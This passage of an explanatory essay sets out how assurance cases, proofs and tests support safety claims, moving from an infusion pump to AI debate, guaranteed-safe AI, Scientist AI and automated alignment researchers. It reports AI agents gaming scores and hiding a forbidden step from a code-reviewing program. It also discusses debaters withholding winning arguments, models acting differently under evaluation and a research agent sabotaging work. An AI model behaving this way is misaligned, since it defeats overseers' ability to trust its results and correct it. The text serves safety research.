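This factor is large only if E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. After 1,000 clean sessions at room temperature, another is expected, so the factor is close to 1. A clean session in a cold room with a five-year-old sensor is less predictable, so it is stronger evidence.

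### Searching for reasons to doubt

People who build a case for a product tend to notice the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) that people who judge a case are also prone to this confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires developers to look for defeaters and record them in the case. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

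An undercutting defeater challenges the support for a claim, for example "the technicians measured only new sensors". A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, for example "old sensors under-read by up to 3 ml". Once someone attaches either defeater to the sensor claim, that claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported rather than false, because the pump may still stay within its limit.

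The developers then investigate. If old sensors do under-read by 3 ml, the developers have to change the pump or the argument, for example by lowering the stop threshold to 96 ml. If the report is a false alarm, they record the evidence against it. In both cases the record stays in the file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how they dealt with it.

A separate team can also build a countercase, which argues that the pump is unsafe. Its job is easier because one strong defeater is enough. Software can help search for defeaters. Murugesan and colleagues translate each claim into an object, a property and an environment so that a program can look for inconsistencies and missing support.

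Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, argues that nobody can have complete knowledge of a system's safety, so the goal should be a well-justified belief. The search for doubts and objections can stop when that belief is indefeasible, meaning that people are confident they have dealt with every one that would change the decision.

Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, but people still have to judge whether they have met it. The proof about the Wi-Fi handshake had been public for 12 years before researchers published the key reinstallation attack. A careful review in 2010 could have concluded that no credible doubt remained and still have been wrong. Indefeasibility is therefore better as a rule for how hard to search for doubts than as a guarantee that the search found them all.

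### Doubts that remain

Some doubts are impractical or impossible to remove. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept these as residual doubts if the risk is small enough. The risk depends on how likely the developers are to be wrong about the doubt and how bad the consequences could be.

A doubt whose risk is above the threshold for concern is "significant", and the developers have to resolve it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many together might exceed it. For example, a program that analyses code may leave some warnings for people to check by hand, and people make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred. A group of minor doubts is "manageable" if the developers show that its combined risk stays below the threshold. Doubts that would not matter even in large numbers, such as warnings about programming style, are "negligible".

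Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed eliminative argumentation from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists establish a theory by ruling out the reasons why it might be false. For the pump, the developers would list everything that could make a session exceed 100 ml and try to eliminate each item. They would write their confidence as i|n, where n is the number of doubts they identified and i is the number they resolved. Confidence ranges from none at 0|n to total at n|n. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of the method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage.

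A count of 9|10 doesn't mean that the pump is 90% likely to be safe, because the unresolved doubt might be trivial, or it might be that the motor often fails to stop. The count also depends on how people divide up the doubts. Splitting "the sensor may be wrong" into ten kinds of sensor error and resolving them all raises the count from 9|10 to 18|19 without any new evidence. A careless team that thinks of only three doubts and resolves them reaches 3|3, while a careful team may be at 39|40.

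Assurance 2.0 can include arguments of this kind. To make one, a developer attaches a claim's exact negation to the claim and then tries to refute the negation. But Bloomfield and Rushby normally argue for the claim directly and use doubts to challenge that argument. Neither approach can address doubts that nobody has thought of.

### Testing the premises or the whole pump

If testers can run the whole pump, is it worth proving a theorem and testing its premises? Assume that the model fits the pump. A session can then exceed 100 ml only if it violates at least one of the four premises, so

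rate of overdoses ≤ v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄,

where vᵢ is the share of sessions that violate premise i.

Suppose each of the four premises passes 3,000 trials without a violation. By the 3/n rule, each violation rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the sum is at most 0.4%. But each of the four limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that they all hold could be as low as 80%. Running the whole pump for 750 clean sessions gives the same 0.4% limit with 95% confidence, so the 12,000 trials of the premises apparently provide weaker evidence than 750 trials of the pump.

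Adding up separate limits is wasteful, however. If the four series of trials are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is

(1 − v₁)ⁿ × (1 − v₂)ⁿ × (1 − v₃)ⁿ × (1 − v₄)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)).

This probability is below 5% whenever the sum of the rates is more than about 3/n. With 3,000 clean trials of each premise, the maker can therefore be 95% confident that the sum is at most 0.1%. But 3,000 clean sessions of the whole pump would give the same limit with a quarter as many trials. The theorem saves effort only if the premises are easier to establish than the limit itself.

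Testing the motor separately may be faster than testing whole sessions. If a session takes an hour and a motor trial takes ten seconds, testers can run 270,000 trials in the time that 750 sessions take. If none of the trials fails, the upper limit on the motor's failure rate is about one in 90,000. The other premises need similar treatment, because the sum of the premises' failure rates can't be smaller than the largest one.

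Testers can also test the premises under harsher conditions than ordinary use. Most ordinary sessions end long before 98 ml and never use the stop function, whereas a tester can stop a hot, worn motor every time. The theorem also covers combinations of extremes that testers would hardly ever see. If the largest sensor error, the fastest flow and the slowest permitted stop each occur independently in one session in 100, all three occur together in one session in a million, and the theorem shows that even this session stays within 100 ml.

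Sometimes much of the evidence already exists. The motor may have a long record in other products, which the maker can reuse if the conditions match. Or engineers may have proved the premise about the controller, which leaves three premises to test.

Tests of the whole pump are still needed. A motor that stops quickly on a workbench may behave differently when it shares a battery with a bright display. Whole-pump tests are the main check on such interactions and on whether the model fits.

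Proofs can also strengthen the predictions that test results support, by providing prior confidence in the software. Without that confidence, n failure-free hours give only an even chance of another n. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident beforehand that the software has no critical faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. The proofs and reviews have to justify that 95% confidence.

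By one calculation, around 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for aircraft at first, because regulators would need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. If nothing goes wrong, the flights in those months become evidence for allowing more flights.

### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two separate protections, or of several versions of one program. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where multiplication is valid. One channel, A, is an ordinary system with a tested failure rate. The other, B, is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails.

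Suppose the pump's normal controller, channel A, fails to stop the motor in one in 1,000 of the sessions that need it. Channel B is a simple circuit with its own sensor, which clamps the tube shut before the volume reaches 100 ml. The engineers have proved its design correct, and they think there is a 1% chance that it isn't perfect after all. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

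To support this figure by testing the complete pump, the maker would need about 300,000 clean sessions that each require a stop.

The multiplication works because B either has a fault or doesn't, and this doesn't change from one session to the next. If A's failure rate is known to be one in 1,000, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails in the next session. The formula is also conservative, because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does.

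The result holds only if each channel can make the system safe without the other, so B can't send its stop order through the motor control that A uses. B must also be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, which rules out a large program with thousands of known bugs. The result covers only design faults, so the maker has to account separately for a clamp that wears out. B might also shut the tube when it shouldn't and deprive a patient of the drug. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such unwanted actions.

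Estimating the 1% is hard. If the engineers relied only on the success of earlier proved designs, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would require 98 perfect designs in a row, and nobody can observe that a design is perfect.

The engineers also don't know the true value of either number, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. For example, discovering that A's designers misunderstood the drug's concentration should make the engineers worry about B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, identify this dependence as the problem that the multiplication leaves unsolved. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough to set a cautious limit on the failure rate.

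A shared mistake can easily account for most of the chance of failure. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the manual gives both design teams the wrong limit, in which case both channels let every overdose through. The overall chance of failure is then about 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵, almost the same as for channel A alone.

### Two arguments with a shared premise

The same problem arises when two arguments support one claim. Suppose an engineer has 10% doubt about the pump theorem's conclusion and 10% doubt about an argument from the prototype's record. If the two arguments failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 1%.

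But if the testers read the delivered volume from the pump's own sensor instead of weighing the fluid, both arguments depend on the sensor being accurate. If there is a 5% chance that it isn't, the chance that both arguments fail is at least 5%. Including the chance that they fail for separate reasons raises this to about 5.3%, more than five times the original figure. Weighing the fluid would remove the shared premise with little extra effort.

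Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in which testing and automatic code analysis each support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. With 95% confidence in the tests and 90% in the analysis, the combined confidence would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5% if the two were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the side claim that the methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. They conclude that a second method adds little if people doubt its independence.

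This calculation seems too pessimistic because its result is lower than the 95% that the tests provide alone, and a second favourable argument shouldn't reduce confidence. If the methods overlap completely, the engineer still has 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

### The dispute over numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for expressing confidence in a whole assurance case as a single number. They changed some details in the inventors' own examples and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

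In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In other examples, one claim had hardly any support, but this was hard to see among many well-supported claims. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, the average is about 95%. But if safety requires all 20 to be true, confidence in safety can't exceed 10%.

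Average confidence also depends on how people divide the claims. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone splits the first claim into ten parts and gives each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. A claim with 10% confidence would fail that judgement, so they would not start the calculation. They also consider the splitting example contrived, because a smaller part of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to give the ten parts the same total weight as the original claim, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

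The reply about soundness works against the most extreme examples. But it means that the yes-or-no judgement does most of the work, and that the number can't serve as an independent check on a bad judgement. It also doesn't settle which formula to use. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in several ways:

| How the three claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
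|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| They all depend on the same grounds, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

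The pump's premises must all be true, so an average is the wrong formula. Someone who wanted an impressive figure could choose the last row, and a reader who saw only "99.7%" could not tell how it had been chosen.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended calculating confidence in an assurance case by multiplying the confidence in each subclaim or by adding up the doubts. They acknowledged that deleting part of an argument could raise the resulting confidence, because fewer doubts remained to count. By December 2025 they no longer recommended either method for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and largely ignore how the argument works. In their newer method, they choose a formula to suit each step of the argument.

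Graydon and Holloway also object that the inventors of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They know of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. To answer this objection, someone would have to calculate confidence for many systems and check whether those with higher figures were safer, not just improve the formulas.

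Working engineers don't seem to have adopted Assurance 2.0 widely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which at most two of 19 practitioners named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case. The sample is small, and low use doesn't show that a method is wrong, but it means there is little practical experience to learn from.

Both verbal and numerical estimates of risk can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" of success in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious worries about rubber seals in cold weather.

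Both sides could accept using numbers only to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is the purpose of their numbers and that the absolute values mean little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopts their method for the same reason. If an engineer has 3% doubt about the pump's sensor and 0.1% about each of the other premises, the next round of testing should probably go to the sensor, even if the real doubts are twice as large.

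## The three classes in claims about AI systems

AI safety researchers have offered theorems, special designs and working prototypes as evidence that people can build safe AI systems. Their arguments are less complete than the ones for seL4 or an airliner's software, partly because some of the AI systems they discuss don't exist yet.

### A theorem about debate

Developers often train AI models by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. This works badly if the questions are too hard for the judges. In AI debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The debaters keep breaking the question into smaller ones until they disagree about something a person can check. In a dispute about a large program, for example, the judge might only have to look up which version of a library the program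 uses.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten statements is false but can't say which.

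In a new version of debate, one AI model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If it is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover uses the same tactic in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point.

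The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, in which the estimator replies to the prover as well as it can and the prover, knowing this, can't do much better. It also assumes that the prover has some way of breaking the question into subclaims that it can answer correctly, and that this breakdown is stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρδ chance of changing. If a conclusion needs two subclaims to be true, ρ is 2, because their chances of error at worst add up. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them did.

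Let d be the number of times the debaters break a claim down. If each of these two premises holds for all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, and training ends close enough to an equilibrium, then

P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

These premises are demanding. If an argument has 1,024 steps that must all be right, the debaters can narrow it down to a single step by halving it ten times. Then ρ = 2, d = 10 and ρᵈ⁺¹ = 2,048. Guaranteeing a correct answer 95% of the time requires ε = 0.01, so each premise may fail on at most about one question in 200,000. Breaking claims into more pieces would mean fewer rounds, but the theorem's limit on the computation the estimator needs includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of pieces. Going from two pieces to ten raises this factor from 64 to about a billion.

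A failure of stability does less damage than one might infer from these numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove separately that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true answers instead of accepting false ones, and the developer can tell from a low reward that training hasn't worked.

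An earlier version of the paper had an error in this main theorem, which three of the co-authors later found and corrected. It defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability. This is a reason for some doubt about the proof as well as its premises. The definitions also include the assumption that an answer is correct if it agrees with what human judgement would imply about the full argument. If the judges share a mistaken belief, the prover can give a false answer without contradicting the theorem.

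### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked out what else a developer would need to show. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre.

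Their argument has four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, and good play means that it rarely gives wrong answers. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, and an agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm. Each of these depends on further premises:

| Premise | Support that Buhl and colleagues give or propose |
|---|---|
| AI models of a realistic size can play the game almost perfectly | A proof |
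| Training finds these models and doesn't get stuck | Weak: for small games whose strategies can all be listed, computers find the equilibrium quickly |
| The debaters don't avoid winning strategies on purpose | Several ideas, but no reliable method |
| A short debate gives nearly the same result as one that explores every possible argument | A proof that the debate method achieves this |
| Small errors in the debate don't change the result | None yet |
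| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, including some on questions with known answers |
| The AI model that stands in for the judges gives the verdicts they would give | Tests of whether it is capable of deception |
| Continued training during use keeps the error rate low | Evidence that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy |
| A small share of errors can't add up to a disaster | The isolated data centre, the resets and the limited range of questions |

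The prover-estimator theorem addresses only the rows that call for a proof. The premise about avoiding strategies is especially important because if an AI model never tries an argument, to keep people from learning about it, training can't reward that argument, and the developer may mistake the result for an equilibrium. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't avoiding winning strategies.

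The premise about judges is also hard to establish. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias that most people share would not. Judges who see only the last small question may also miss a trick in which a debater gives the same word different meanings in different subclaims. In experiments, debate has helped judges who lack information that the debaters have, but so far this benefit has not appeared when the debaters know little or nothing extra.

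For the last premise, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is the worst one possible. An agent that takes a million actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 errors, so the company would have to show that 1,000 coordinated acts of sabotage couldn't cause a disaster before retraining takes effect. The company might be able to show this for an isolated research agent, but it would be much harder for an agent that runs a power station, where one act could be enough to cause a disaster.

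Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch is still useful because it shows that the main gaps are in the premises about training, stability and judges, and that more work on the central theorem would not fill them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues first stated this aim in full in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They ask for a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, called a world model, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The pump theorem has the same form, and its world model consists of the limits on the sensor, fluid and motor.

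The framework grades each of these parts separately. The levels for the world model start with no model and rise through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a model that experts have audited. A level near the top requires a proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics. The levels for the specification run from none to a complete statement of what people want, and those for the verifier run from no numerical guarantee to a formal proof. Separate grades are a good idea because even a flawless proof provides little evidence about the world if the simulator is poor.

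The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Success was supposed to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

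The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that he had stopped a competition for a team to develop specialised AI models because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for the specialised models to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and it cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems.

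Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight new projects with a total of £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. ARIA opened another call for proposals in September 2026.

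The change moves ARIA's programme towards theorems with premises that are easier to check. Engineers can describe exactly what a program may do to a computer's memory, while a description of a power grid always leaves something out. Ammann expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, people will mostly need to examine the specifications and assumptions. The change isn't evidence that proofs about the physical world are impossible, because ARIA's stated reasons don't include the failure of such a proof.

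### Scientist AI: a design without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to avoid dangerous goals by building an AI model that only predicts.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. The paper introduced a design called Scientist AI, which leaves out the goals and greatly restricts the means to act.

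In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the predictor in an AI system. Its training data keep "author A wrote X" separate from "X is true", so a text in which someone lies or seeks power counts as evidence about that person, not as an example to imitate. Training compares the predictor's answers with a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

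A predictor could still be dangerous if it underestimated the harm, and the theorem limits the chance that training produces one that does. Group all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so

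P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The algebra is simple, so nearly all the doubt is about R and C, for which Bengio and colleagues offer arguments instead of measurements.

They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. If a disaster needed 30 separate underestimates, each with an even chance of occurring by accident, all 30 would occur together about once in a billion times. This reasoning is much weaker if the errors share a cause. A predictor with one blind spot could make all 30 at once, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

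Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the effects of a prediction. In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published prediction influences the direction. A predictor with a goal might steer the number towards 10 from both sides. A predictor that treats left and right alike can't do this, because any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes are symmetrical, and they haven't worked out how far it extends in realistic cases.

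The claim holds only for AI models with this design. Suppose a developer trains two versions of the predictor and, as routine quality control, keeps the one that made fewer errors after release. Predictions can influence events, so this choice might favour a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true. Selecting the predictor this way would break the premise about training. Reinforcement learning that rewards good outcomes in the world would also break it, so the argument does not support the claim for AI models trained with that method.

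The safety case for the design also assumes that the predictor has enough data to learn how the meanings of words combine. It further assumes that true explanations will prevail over false ones that fit the same texts, and that a capable agent is unlikely to arise from random starting weights. Tests could support the assumption about meaning, but it is much harder to test from the outside whether training has favoured hidden goals.

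Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labeling step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee leaves out misuse, hostile queries, honest mistakes, and agents or groups of predictors built on the design. It also measures harm by what the available data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, so it can't cover a danger that the data don't reveal.

The claim that people can catch an AI model's bad intentions by reading its reasoning holds only for models that do the relevant reasoning in readable text.

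### Automated alignment researchers

The prototype is a group of AI agents at Anthropic that look for ways to train better behaviour into other AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small AI model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

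A separate program scored every method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. It also rejected methods that clearly harmed the AI model's general abilities.

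The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still helped on AI models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in almost every setting of a separate audit in which another AI model holds long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results show that automated researchers can improve measured behaviour in small AI models. A method counts as a success if it makes a bad behaviour less common, so success doesn't mean that the behaviour disappeared.

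The agents' success with ten behaviours is limited evidence that they would succeed with an eleventh. Even if the ten were a random sample, ten successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most about 26%, as with ten failure-free pumps. But Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that many researchers had studied and that had good benchmarks, which probably made them easier. The attempts also weren't independent, since the same AI model did the research each time and the ten experiments used only five target models.

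Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents could do so repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people then refine the best ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for one of the researchers.

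Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others had imitated the benchmark in their training data or hidden a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The real figure could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cheating. The unseen benchmark and the separate audit give some protection, because most of these tricks wouldn't improve results on tests that the agents had no access to.

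*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong if companies relied on such agents for harder problems. Much alignment research has no benchmark, and people struggle to judge whether an answer is right. The agents' work might then contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company would wrongly believe that its next AI model was safe. This could happen even if no agent intended harm. Anthropic's results neither confirm nor rule out this worry, because the experiment used only problems with measurable answers.

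### How reviewers assess these claims

Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for their most capable future systems, so reviewers will have to judge arguments like these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tested Assurance 2.0 on an argument that an AI model cannot give much help with cyberattacks. The researchers found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence in the argument, though trying to do so helped improve it. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they had AI models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. Such a panel is cheap to run, but its members may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

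A more basic criticism is that AI safety cases often come too late. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AI researchers borrowed the term from industries such as aviation, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers instead tend to write one after developing a system, to justify releasing it.

This criticism doesn't apply equally to all the work described here. The debate sketch and Scientist AI both set out premises before anyone has built the system, when designers can still change it. The results on automated researchers came after the systems were built, but developers could use the same tests repeatedly during training. None of the three begins, as a hazard analysis for an infusion pump would, with a full list of the ways a particular system could harm people.

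Reviewers also need to know whether anyone else can repeat a result. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, and most of their experiments used AI models that anyone can download, so another laboratory could check those results. In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, after which it scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment without access to the early version, so for now they have to rely on Anthropic's account.

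### Proof first or tests first

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only way to keep very capable AI under control. Part of the appeal is that people don't have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a small checker can accept or reject it. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because engineers can design programs that are easy to verify and refuse to run the others.

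Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. This has largely come true for software, since AI agents wrote most of the proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt library. Dalrymple adds that proof checkers are good for training AI models. A program can pass a set of tests by cheating, but it must be correct in every case to pass a proof checker. The bugs that AI models found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that cheating a checker is still possible, though much harder.

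Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for proving things about the world. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Other critics answered that nobody can use the fundamental laws alone to work out in detail how water freezes. Scientists instead use approximations fitted to measurements.

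The critics seem right about how science works, but useful proofs are still possible. An engineer measured the infusion pump's maximum flow rate rather than deriving it from quantum physics, and the theorem that relies on that measurement is still worth having. The main difficulty is that an AI system can affect far more things than a pump can, so its world model would need many more measured premises, including some about how people behave.

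Harm is also hard to specify. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But proving that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in another company's database would require a model of every system the program might contact. A similar proof for a piece of synthetic DNA would involve all of human biology. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

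Omohundro responded with a narrower aim. He wants to prove that software, hardware and cryptographic keys can resist attacks by AI, which doesn't require a proof about the AI system's own behaviour. There is good evidence that this can work. In an American military research programme, several systems with verified components, including seL4, withstood expert attackers, and one of the systems was a manned helicopter. But Omohundro accepts that an AI system which hid and gathered its own resources could be a huge problem, and secure infrastructure would not be enough to stop it.

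People who would rather test first can point out that the most doubtful premises are questions of fact. Only experiments can show whether judges share a bias, or whether debaters hold back their best arguments. Tests also help with today's AI models. Anthropic's agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour within days, and nobody has defined flattery formally enough to prove its absence. If developers waited for proofs, they would leave in place faults that they already know how to reduce.

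Those who put proof first reply that tests are least reliable when they matter most. Some AI models can tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and a very rare disaster may not occur in any practical number of trials. A proof covers untested cases, as long as its premises hold in them.

Whether proof or testing is better depends on the claim. Proof is better for "this program never reveals the key", because the harm has an exact definition and an attacker will look for the one exception. Tests are better for "this AI model rarely flatters its users", because the harm is vague but common enough to measure. Neither works well yet for the claim that a highly capable AI model won't secretly work against the people who run it, because that harm is hard to define and the model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Debate and Scientist AI are attempts to support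 this kind of claim, but both currently depend on premises about training that nobody knows how to check.
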